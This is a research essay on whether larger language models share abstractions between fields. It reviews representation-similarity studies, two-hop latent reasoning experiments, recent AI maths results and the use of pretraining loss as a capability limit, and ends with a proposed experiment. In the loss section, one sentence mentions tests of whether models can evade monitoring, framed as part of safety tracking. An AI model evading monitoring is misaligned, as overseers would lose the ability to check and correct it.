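where X and Y are the two models' representations of the same items. Cov(X, Y) is a table that records how each number in one representation varies with each number in the other, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. A score of 1 means that the two have the same shape, apart from rotation and overall scale.

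*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. When the number of items is limited, wide representations always contain some accidental correlations. If two representations of n items are independent random numbers with the same width d, their uncorrected CKA is about d/(n + d). For 1,024 items, that is 0.2 at a width of 256 and 0.8 at a width of 4,096.

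Depth adds to the problem because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. For two 12-layer models, there are 144 pairs of layers that could score high by chance, and for two 40-layer models there are 1,600.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that each picture had the wrong one, and repeating the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. They then found the score τ that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time, and rescaled the real score s as

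calibrated score = (s − τ)/(1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.40 with τ = 0.30 becomes 0.14.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. So most of the apparent convergence in overall shape came from width and depth, but stronger language models agreed more with vision models on which items were similar.

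*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the surviving agreement isn't only local. The researchers connected all the items in each representation with the shortest possible network of links and counted the links that two models had in common. These networks span the whole dataset, and their agreement also rose with capability after the same correction. Agreement weakened when the researchers also required the links' lengths to match, but their strictest settings make weaker agreement almost inevitable. At the middle setting, a link counts for only 37% of its full value if its lengths in the two models differ by 1%, and for practically nothing if they differ by 10%.

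### A million pictures instead of a thousand

Koepke and colleagues raise the more serious objection that 1,024 items are too few to show whether models agree on fine details. If a collection has only two captioned pictures of cars, the vision model and the language model will probably both choose the second as the nearest neighbour of the first. With a million pictures, the vision model may pick a car seen from the same angle while the language model picks a caption about the same make.

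Enlarging the collection to 15 million items reduced the score for DINOv2 and OpenLlama from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. At a million items, stronger language models no longer agreed more with vision models when k, the number of neighbours compared, stayed at 10. They did when k grew to 1% of the collection, so larger models seem to agree on broad categories but not on finer distinctions. By this argument, the "local" agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction was also coarse, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1%.

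Newer language models don't clearly continue the trend, even on the original 1,024 items. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 models and found that alignment levelled off among the strongest when they measured strength by tests of reasoning and knowledge. The trend partly continued when they used measures closer to text prediction.

The captions themselves can distort comparisons between sizes. One person may describe a picture as a dog on a beach and another as a sunny afternoon by the sea. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, separates this noise from real disagreement by using several captions per scene:

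observed CKA = CKA* × A_picture × A_text

CKA* is the alignment between the models' average representations of each scene, and each A is a reliability between 0 and 1. If CKA* is 0.5 and a single caption has a reliability of 0.6, a test with one caption per picture gives 0.3.

In the Pythia language models, observed alignment fell as model size increased, largely because larger models represented different captions of the same scene less consistently. After the correction, the trend with size depended on the dataset. Two captions of the same scene mention different details, and a better model may represent more of them, so the inconsistency isn't necessarily a defect.

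Only part of the rise in agreement between models with size therefore remains after correcting for chance and width, and mostly for coarse categories. Even full convergence wouldn't show whether a model shares features between fields, because the hypothesis concerns agreement between two models, not sharing between subjects within one. Two models could have identical representations and both represent the growth of bacteria entirely separately from the growth of sales.

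### From words to context

A model can't recognise saturating growth from single words, because "growth" also occurs in texts about tumours, children and character. It has to represent what the word means in context. *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) introduces a way to measure this in models with 1 million to 12 billion parameters. The method scales every representation to the same length, which places it on a sphere, and compares it with 50 reference points scattered over the surface. Conklin uses these comparisons to estimate how far the representations of one word spread out and how much those of different words overlap.

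Conklin followed five versions of the language model BERT during two million training steps. In roughly the first 100,000 steps, each word acquired its own region of the model's representation space. For the rest of training, these regions spread and overlapped, while the representations of two-word and three-word sequences became more distinct. The 410-million-parameter version of Pythia went through broadly similar stages.

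Conklin also concludes that a model's size affects the structure of its representations. In the later OLMo2 results, the larger models devoted less of their representations to individual tokens and more to context, which suggests what that effect is. Both sets of measurements cover only a few tokens of context, though.

Small models form abstractions about grammar. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, studied GPT-2 small (about 124 million parameters) at 450 points during training. They compared its predictions after verbs of giving, such as "sell", with those after verbs of motion, such as "walk". The model began to distinguish the two classes about 50 training steps before it began to distinguish verbs within a class. For two other classes, both distinctions began to appear at the same time. GPT-2 small evidently didn't have to memorise each verb before it learned what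 the class had in common.

*(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (Studdiford and Misra, 2026) tested whether a grammatical abstraction works for words that a model has learned from pictures. The researchers added invented nouns to versions of Qwen3-VL with 2 and 4 billion parameters. They showed the models one creature or several with the same caption, so that only the picture revealed whether the noun was singular or plural. The models then matched verbs to the new nouns at rates well above chance, and they used the same mechanism as for ordinary nouns. However, the researchers had frozen everything except the embeddings of the new words, so the models could not build a second mechanism, which they could do in ordinary training.

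### The same sum in astronomy and accounting

The Transformer Circuits study also contains an example involving different subjects. While tracing how Haiku adds 36 and 59, the researchers found a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They then searched other texts for places where the feature was active.

One was a table of astronomical measurements. A measurement began at minute 6 and the earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted it would end at minute 45. Another was a business table with costs that rose by the same amount each month. A third was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995.

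The researchers tested the citation example by replacing the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model uses this feature to work out the last digit. Haiku also reuses its addition features in computer code. For the expression (4 + 5) * 3, features for 4 + 5 would normally push the model to answer 9, but other features indicate that a multiplication follows, and the model answers 27.

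This fits the definition of a cross-domain abstraction, although the shared structure is a single entry in an addition table. It also shows that a model can have one procedure where Kumar and colleagues suspected GPT-3 had several. The citation is the most impressive case because nothing in it resembles a sum and the founding year isn't in the text. The model has to detect that addition is needed, and the researchers say they don't yet know how it does this. Detecting when the abstraction applies would be the hard part for saturating growth too.

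The example comes from one model, so it can't show whether sharing between subjects increases with size. Sums are also common in many kinds of text, so even a small model would benefit from storing them once.

### Why languages are the easier case

A model can learn that two languages correspond from paired data such as translated books, subtitles, dictionaries and language courses. There is little paired data for different fields. A few texts point out that ecology and marketing both use the logistic equation, but more remote analogies may appear in only a handful of sentences or none. Howe and Wingate's networks often failed to merge two codes even when much of their training text was paired, so a model that shares features between French and Chinese has had a lot of help from paired data that it won't get for different fields.

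Another advantage, besides paired data, is that people write about much the same things in every language, so models trained on different languages learn to arrange meanings in similar ways. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares models that were each trained separately on a single language. Their representations of sentences with the same meaning had a similar arrangement, and the similarity rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes.

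Those models have similar arrangements but don't share features, because nothing one model learns can improve another. Networks also represented cloned codes separately, even though the codes have exactly the same structure. But if a model starts to connect two languages, each match makes the next one easier to find. Once "dog" and "chien" are linked, the words that occur near them are good candidates for further matches.

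Two fields have only some concepts in common. Suppose that ecology and marketing each have 5,000 concepts, and that saturating growth links ten in one field to ten in the other. The remaining 99.8% have no counterpart, so the overall arrangement of one field's concepts is a poor guide to the other's. Measures such as CKA and shared neighbours would give the two fields a score close to chance, even if the model had a single perfect representation of the logistic equation.

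The next tokens differ as well. After a sentence about growth that slows, an English text and its French translation continue with the same content, while a biologist goes on to discuss nutrients and a marketing manager goes on to discuss advertising. A shared representation of saturating growth therefore helps a model, but the model also has to keep the two subjects apart to predict what comes next.

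Remote analogies are probably also harder to learn because they are scarce in training text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) finds that language models agree more closely on common words than on rare ones, and attributes the difference to a lack of data. If this holds for analogies too, models will represent the remote ones least reliably. Larger models retain rare examples better, so size might matter more for sharing features between fields than between languages, provided that the training text contains some examples.

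## Do larger models connect fields better in use?

A model could share features between subjects and still fail to join two ideas when the link would be useful. Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei about this kind of failure in 2023. Patel thought a moderately intelligent person who had memorised as much as a language model would, for example, notice that two different things cause the same symptom and so find a cure. The economist Tyler Cowen returned to the question in 2025 in *Dwarkesh’s Question*, on Marginal Revolution. Cowen had joked in 2023 that models had already made such connections and "we just haven't asked them". By 2025 he was less sure, and Patel had still not heard a good answer.

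People have made discoveries this way. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, with unusually thick blood, while others reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. Nobody had connected the two findings, and Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment. The reasoning requires only two facts, but they came from groups of researchers who didn't read each other's work.

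### Discoveries since 2023

Models have made many discoveries, at least in mathematics. In July 2025 several solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), though those problems had known answers. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 research problems, as Retraction Watch reported that month. The same day it released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can give even slightly better answers than the standard methods do for many optimisation problems. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s.

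In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 LessWrong post, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The models did more than find counterexamples, which made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

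Patel's complaint that models had made no discoveries is therefore out of date. It is harder to tell from a list of solved problems whether models make discoveries by connecting fields. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that the construction in the AI proof is completely new. Inventing a construction differs from noticing that a known method in one field solves a problem in another.

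Some problems reward knowledge of two fields. The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős's best arrangement was a suitably scaled square grid, which works because of a fact from number theory: some whole numbers are the sum of two squares in many ways. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and an internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Thomas Bloom curates a large online list of Erdős's problems, and Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a similar hope that modern techniques Erdős didn't know would settle many of the obscure ones. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the list changed from open to solved, but in some cases someone had only rediscovered or checked a solution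 that was years old. A solved problem may therefore reflect a new link between fields, a new construction or a good search of the literature.

None of this can be credited to size. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish these models' parameter counts, and the models also differ from those of 2023 in their training data, their reinforcement learning and how much they reason before answering. The speed-up is also hard to measure. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) concludes that AI has probably accelerated mathematics, and notes that submissions of new papers doubled in some areas in less than a year, but finds the value of the additional work difficult to estimate.

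### Questions that combine several sciences

Controlled tests can at least compare models of known size on the same questions. *XDomainBench* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, contains 8,598 conversations across 20 scientific fields. Each conversation draws on one to four fields and has several questions that build on earlier ones, which the model must answer without looking anything up. A conversation counts as a success if the share of correct answers exceeds a fixed threshold. The table gives the success rate on problems with definite answers.

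| Models | One field | Two fields | Three fields | Four fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large models, average | 38.7 | 28.1 | 26.7 | 27.1 |
| Six small models, average | 32.3 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 31.3 | 26.8 | 28.7 | 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 39.6 | 26.6 | 27.7 | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 35.8 | 27.3 | 28.2 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 28.8 | 25.2 | 26.9 |
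| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.6 | 46.4 | 48.5 | 49.4 |

In Gong and colleagues' averages, the large models lost 11.6 points between one field and four and the small ones lost 6.4, although they write that small models deteriorate more steeply as fields are added. The three Qwen models are a better comparison because they belong to one family. Among them, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the success rate by about four points with four fields and by roughly the same amount with one, so the larger model was slightly better overall but did not cope better with additional fields.

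The benchmark's ranking of models doesn't seem reliable, though. Mixtral, an old model with 47 billion parameters, scored far higher than GPT-5.2 even on questions from a single field, which is unlikely to reflect a real difference in scientific knowledge. The scoring compares the words of an answer with those of a reference answer, so it may favour some styles of writing. When the researchers had a language model judge whether answers were correct in meaning, scores were higher but fell in much the same way, from 37.1% with one field to 26.8% with four, so the decline itself seems real.

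A lower score on questions that span more fields also doesn't prove that models fail to connect them. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of knowing what a question requires from each field. Even if it combined that knowledge perfectly, it would answer 80% of one-field questions correctly, 64% of two-field questions and 41% of four-field questions. Gong and colleagues also chose combinations of fields whose questions had similar wording, then checked that the combinations made realistic scenarios. Their benchmark tests neighbouring sciences and provides little evidence about distant pairs such as ecology and marketing.

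### Joining two facts without writing anything down

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by testing the smallest possible connection, a question that takes two facts to answer. For example, answering "Where was Russ's spouse born?" requires the facts that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a certain city. A model that writes out its reasoning can first name Hay and then retrieve the city. To answer immediately, it has to identify Hay internally and use that result to retrieve Hay's birthplace.

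Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained four existing models on invented facts of this kind, so that none could have read the answers before. They used 693 chains of two facts. For 450 of these, the training data also included the combined question, to teach the models how to answer such questions. For the other 243, the models learned only the separate facts. All four models, including GPT-4o, recalled the separate facts and answered the combined questions well when they could write out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer without writing them out.

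One possible reason is the order of the layers, since an ordinary network can't go back to an early layer for the second fact. Balesni and colleagues tested this by training a version of Llama 3 to store first facts in its early layers and second facts in later ones, but it still failed. If the order had been the only obstacle, models that stored facts at random should have answered about half the questions, because the facts would have been in the right order about half the time. Looping through the same layers probably helps for other reasons too.

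The models succeeded when the two facts had appeared in the same training document or were together in the prompt. They could also often combine an invented fact with one from their original training. For example, a model told that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. The same-document result is discouraging for connections between fields, because an ecology result and a marketing result rarely appear in the same document. The result with invented facts is more hopeful, because it means a model can use new information together with its existing knowledge.

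These experiments do not establish the effect of model size. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* by training networks with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had a friend and an enemy. All three networks correctly answered 93 to 94% of questions about single facts, but only about 1% of questions that combined facts, such as when someone's closest friend was born. Adding combined facts about some of the people to the training text raised accuracy on new questions about those people to as much as 76%. For people who had never appeared in a combined fact, accuracy stayed at 1 to 2% with every kind of additional text.

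Karmim and colleagues conclude that the networks lacked the right training examples rather than capacity, because adding parameters can't supply a missing training signal. This is convincing for networks of this size, but it doesn't rule out a change at much larger sizes. Real text also contains many incidental combinations that their biographies left out.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) did find an advantage for larger networks in a test that put all the facts in the prompt. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, then named, for each of three other people, which of the first three was born in the same year. The model had to complete a sentence giving the birth year of someone in the second group. Transformers with 1.3 and 3 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens of the same web text, scored close to the one-third expected from guessing among the three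 years. Those with 8 billion reached about 50%, but lost most of the gain when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements.

This is one of the few results in which only the larger models began to make a connection, with the same data for every size. Storage can't be the reason, because the prompt gave the models everything they needed in only about 100 tokens. The 8-billion-parameter models had 32 layers, compared with 24 in the smallest models, and were twice as wide. Other 8-billion-parameter designs, which replace the usual attention mechanism with a running memory, stayed near the guessing rate, so extra parameters evidently helped only in a suitable design.

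Depth is a plausible part of the explanation. Yao, Du and colleagues (*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, 2025) trained small networks on chains of two, three and four facts. The number of layers needed grew in proportion to the length of the chain, while the amount of training data needed grew exponentially. Larger models usually have more layers, but on long chains they would run short of training examples long before they ran short of layers.

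Storage may matter after all when the facts are in the parameters. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, measured how many facts networks of different sizes could hold while answering two-fact questions. Their results suggested that a network has to learn each fact twice to answer directly, but only once if it writes out the steps. Plausibly, it needs one copy where it looks up the first fact and another where it looks up the second. If so, connecting facts silently takes about twice the room, and a small model would run out sooner. However, when the researchers probed the networks' internal activity for duplicate facts, they found no evidence of them. They also trapped very small networks in memorising each combined answer separately, even though combining the facts would have worked better. By Hinton's argument, these networks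 should have combined the facts, since they had the most to gain from compression.

### Rubidium and the Nobel Prize

Real-world facts give a better picture of large models if nobody has published the combined answer. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) wrote questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year given by 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Rubidium is element 37, and the 1937 prize went to Roger Martin du Gard. Very few texts would mention both facts, so a model almost certainly has to combine them.

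| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance with four facts. The large improvement since GPT-4 is unlikely to come from parameters alone. GPT-4 failed nine times out of ten, and if it really had 1.8 trillion parameters, it was larger than most models today. Claude Opus 4 also did better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

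The same model did better when Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. On questions that required two facts, Gemini 3 Pro rose from 46% to 60% and Opus 4 from 17% to 31%. The added numbers contain no information about rubidium or literature, but they give the network more positions at which to compute before it must answer. Greenblatt used a workaround to stop Gemini from reasoning in writing, and acknowledges a small chance that it sometimes did so unseen.

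A question about rubidium and literature spans two subjects only trivially, because it specifies which facts to combine and how. Swanson, by contrast, had to notice for himself that fish oil might be relevant to Raynaud's syndrome.

### Finding a rule in scattered documents

In a different kind of test, no single document contains the answer. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about how far an unnamed place, "City 50337", was from known cities. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no single distance would reveal the location. They then asked the model to name the city without showing it any of the distances. Across five hidden cities, the model answered correctly 56% of the time. It could also use the result, for example to choose a food that people eat in the city's country.

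In another task, GPT-3.5 received only the inputs and outputs of simple functions, such as an input of 19 and an output of 6 for a function that divides by three and rounds down. It could often write the function's definition, and could work backwards from an output to an input. Inferring a function from examples is similar to recognising saturating growth in scattered measurements, as a scientist might. The model did much worse when each example came from one of two hidden functions and nothing indicated that there were two.

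GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted. On three of them, it did no better than GPT-3.5 at the task it was trained on, so its advantage was in drawing a more general conclusion from the same examples. But Treutlein and colleagues warn against attributing this to size, because the two models may have differed in other ways, as may the methods OpenAI used to fine-tune them.

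Later studies have mostly examined how models do this. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) finds that adding a single fixed direction to a model's internal activity reproduces several such results. Training on narrow examples may therefore just push the model towards a concept it already has, such as Paris, which would be easier than discovering a new structure. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) finds that one mechanism produces both correct and false inferences in five models. A model that learns to associate two concepts applies the association even when neither causes the other, so it makes more mistakes as it makes more connections.

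Size mattered more in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), where models had to infer a hidden rule from sparse feedback during a conversation and adapt their answers to it. Among the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, the share of sessions in which they succeeded rose roughly as a power of parameter count, though people still succeeded more often. The researchers speculate that larger models have more room to represent the hidden rule separately from the details of each case. If they are right, that would support the claim that models are too small, but the rule concerned one artificial task, and the examples were in the conversation rather than scattered through training text.

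### Knowing both facts but not recalling them

Models may fail to connect fields because they can't recall what they have stored. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models with ten questions per fact and eight answers to each question. They found that leading models had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts in the test but often failed to recall them without reasoning first.

Recall was worst for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. But without written reasoning, it recalled only 63.3% of the obscure facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Reasoning raised recall of the obscure facts by 20.1 points.

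Written reasoning makes a model more likely to recall the facts it needs to connect two specialised fields, even though its parameters stay the same. If a connection needs one obscure fact from each field, and the model recalls them independently, the chance of recalling both is the square of the recall rate for one. Without written reasoning, the model recalls each fact 63.3% of the time and both 40% of the time. With it, these rates rise to 83.4% and 70%.

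In the models built for reasoning, reasoning helped more with recalling stored facts than with working out facts that a model hadn't stored. It recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't directly recall, and at most 20% of those it hadn't stored. Answers to the same question also became more consistent, so the models weren't succeeding just by making more varied guesses.

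If models missed connections mainly because of poor recall rather than size, they should make most of them after writing down the facts they had learned about both fields. Small and large models should also do about equally well when the prompt supplies the facts. Balesni and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their models easily combined facts when they wrote them out or when both were in the prompt. Allen-Zhu's results don't fit it, because models with up to 3 billion parameters failed even when the prompt supplied all the facts. However, those models had not been trained to reason and had to answer immediately.

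The same distinction helps explain why a model can recall some facts in one language but not in another. But Calderon and colleagues asked for one named fact at a time. A question about Raynaud's syndrome doesn't prompt the model to recall fish oil, and longer reasoning about blood vessels may never lead to it.

### Models that never go looking

Gwern proposes in *LLM Daydreaming* that models miss links between fields because nothing makes them look for any. People have stray thoughts when they aren't working on anything, and occasionally one connects two ideas they learned years apart. A language model computes only when it receives a prompt, and it doesn't learn from its own answers.

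Gwern's remedy is a loop that runs in the background. A program draws two concepts at random from a large store, and one model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious. A second model judges whether the result is new, coherent and useful. Good results go back into the store, where they can be combined with other concepts, and may later serve as training data. He guesses that this could make a model up to twenty times as expensive to use, because almost no pair yields a good result.

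Judging which links are valuable may be the harder problem. A store of 100,000 concepts contains about five billion pairs. If one pair in a million has a valuable link, there are 5,000 valuable pairs. A judge that wrongly accepts one worthless pair in a thousand would pass five million of them, so only about one accepted pair in a thousand would be valuable. Someone would then have to test the accepted ideas in a laboratory or a market to find the valuable ones.

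Mathematics largely avoids this problem because a computer can check a proof. About 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with code for such a check, according to the Xena Project. This may be one reason the discoveries Patel was waiting for came first in mathematics, while the kind of medical connection he described still needs a clinical trial.

If a lack of searching, rather than model size, were the main cause, the loop should produce good new connections from existing models, and more of them as it examines more pairs. A larger model would help little more than extra attempts by a smaller one. The October results support part of this argument. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, which means that much of the yield came from trying many problems. An earlier result suggests that the search can be cheap.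 In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI puts the cost of finding the ten solutions at roughly $2,000 of tokens.

The same results count against the idea that a model needs to daydream or keep learning before it can find anything new. The model needed a good question instead, and people had supplied thousands of them. The results don't show whether a model could have chosen the questions itself, which is the ability Gwern thinks is missing.

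In his post on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson suggests asking models directly for connections between fields. He says that most of his own contributions came from applying knowledge from one field to problems in another, and that he became more productive as he learned more fields. He argues that academia neglects such work, partly because organisers of an event on two subjects invite the most prestigious people from each and overlook those who specialise in the overlap. As a result, the beliefs of distant fields often contradict each other. He proposes that models find these contradictions, replace the conflicting views with consistent ones, and repeat the process with the improved views.

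Hanson's method needs far fewer comparisons than Gwern's, and a contradiction is easier to recognise than an interesting idea. If the main obstacle is that nobody has asked, a systematic comparison using current models should quickly produce many findings. Most should come from pairs of fields whose researchers seldom read each other's work, and repeating the comparison with a larger model should add relatively little. If the smaller model instead interpreted both fields correctly but still missed contradictions that the larger one found, Hanson's explanation would be insufficient.

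## What experiment would show whether more parameters unlock such abstractions?

If a larger model finds a contradiction between two fields that a smaller one misses, its size is only one possible reason. Released models also differ in age and in the text, computation and methods used to train them. Even within one family, developers sometimes train the small models on the outputs of the large ones.

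Experimenters need to train their own networks, because anyone who compares a new large model with an old small one will mistake some of the progress made between their releases for an effect of size. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. A simple formula predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its release date and the loss of its base model (the model before reinforcement learning). Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models improved overall.

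### What should stay equal?

Experimenters comparing networks that differ only in size still need a rule for how long to train each one. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The table uses Besiroglu and colleagues' scaling law to compare a network of 1 billion parameters with one of 10 billion under four such rules.

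| Held equal | Tokens, 1 billion | Tokens, 10 billion | Loss, 1 billion | Loss, 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 100 billion | 100 billion | 2.37 | 2.17 |
| Computation | 100 billion | 10 billion | 2.37 | 2.44 |
| Loss | 100 billion | 15 billion | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Training until loss stops falling | unlimited | unlimited | 2.17 | 1.98 |

If both networks train on the same data, the larger one uses ten times as much computation, which could explain any advantage it has. If both use the same amount of computation, the larger one trains on a tenth as much text and predicts slightly worse. It also gets a tenth as many examples of any rare structure, so this comparison could hide a real benefit of size.

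If the two networks have equal loss, better average prediction can't explain why one connects fields better than the other. But the larger network stops training after 15 billion tokens. If a structure appears once in a million tokens, the larger network trains on 15,000 examples of it and the smaller one on 100,000. If the larger network still connects fields better, that would be strong evidence that size helps. A worse result would be hard to interpret, because it could be due to having fewer examples.

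Training until the loss stops falling gives the small network every chance. Huang and colleagues define a gain as "learnable via data scaling" if a smaller network could match it with enough data, and as "learnable via model scaling" if it could not match it even with unlimited data. They define this for loss, but the same test works for transfer between fields. If T is a score for transfer, size is the limit when

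T(small network, unlimited data) < T(large network, limited data).

Loss can level off long before a network learns a general rule, so the small network should be trained well past the point where its loss looks flat.

### Is loss the right yardstick?

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed perplexity as a measure for comparing developers' models and informing shared safety standards. Labs would agree on perplexity limits and not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss, or logarithm of perplexity, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

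Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that these figures use natural logarithms. A loss of 0.91 means the model gave the correct next token a geometric average probability of e^(−0.91), or 40%. At a loss of 0.76, that probability is 47%. Raschka notes that loss measures prediction rather than success at tasks, but finds it fascinating how well it still tracks perceived performance.

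Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argues that it makes a poor limit because it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. The table gives the figures behind this objection, from Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The two companies measure loss on different text, so losses are comparable only within a company.

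| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o at nearly the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a period in which OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, with GPT-4.5 the one exception because of its larger size. A larger network improved prediction, but training models to reason raised the scores more. In Faisal's report, Kaplan concludes that a model's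 loss roughly indicates its minimum capability but doesn't limit how capable it can be.

Kaplan has two further objections to a limit on loss. Developers could easily make their loss look worse, for instance by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, as 机器之心 recounts. The limit would also push them towards smaller base models with more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Kaplan would track loss alongside a capability score, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

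Even without reinforcement learning, loss can fail to show whether a network has learned an abstraction. Suppose two networks each answer two yes-or-no questions. Network A gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 both times, while network B gives it 0.9 on the first question and 0.4 on the second. Their losses are identical, because 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.9 × 0.4, but A gives the right answer the higher probability on both questions and B does so only on the first. If the second question is the one that needs a link between fields, comparing losses would miss that only A favors the right answer there.

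Studies of models with equal loss have mostly compared general capability, as Ivanov did. The closest evidence on generalising from rare examples is from the injected-task runs, in which small networks at first kept up with larger ones of equal loss, then stopped improving on the rarest task. With cloned vocabularies, copied starting values removed the whole loss penalty, but Gaber and colleagues found that facts still transferred incompletely. No study seems to have matched language models by loss and then compared how well they carry a structure from one field to another.

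The measured loss also depends on the tokenizer and the dataset, as Mowshowitz points out. Ivanov corrected for the tokenizer and found that measuring loss on code, web text or a mixture hardly changed the result. Experimenters who train their own networks can use one tokenizer throughout.

The other problem is reasoning time, because models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens. The capability indexes show no break to match the acceleration that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's loss, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR tentatively attributes this mismatch to such differences. A network's transfer may therefore depend on how much it can write before answering, and a test with only one time limit could rank the networks wrongly.

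### A proposed experiment

Nobody has run the experiment proposed here. It combines planted tasks and separate vocabularies with questions that a network can answer only by linking two fields.

The experimenter starts by inventing the fields. One is a chemistry with 97 imaginary substances and the other a royal court with 97 imaginary offices. Every substance and office has a hidden number from 0 to 96 and a made-up name with its own token, so the two fields share none of their special terms. The same law governs both. When item a meets item b at dawn, they produce the item with the number

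a² + b (mod 97),

and when they meet at dusk, they produce

5ab + 11 (mod 97).

Items 10 and 20 produce item 23 at dawn and item 41 at dusk.

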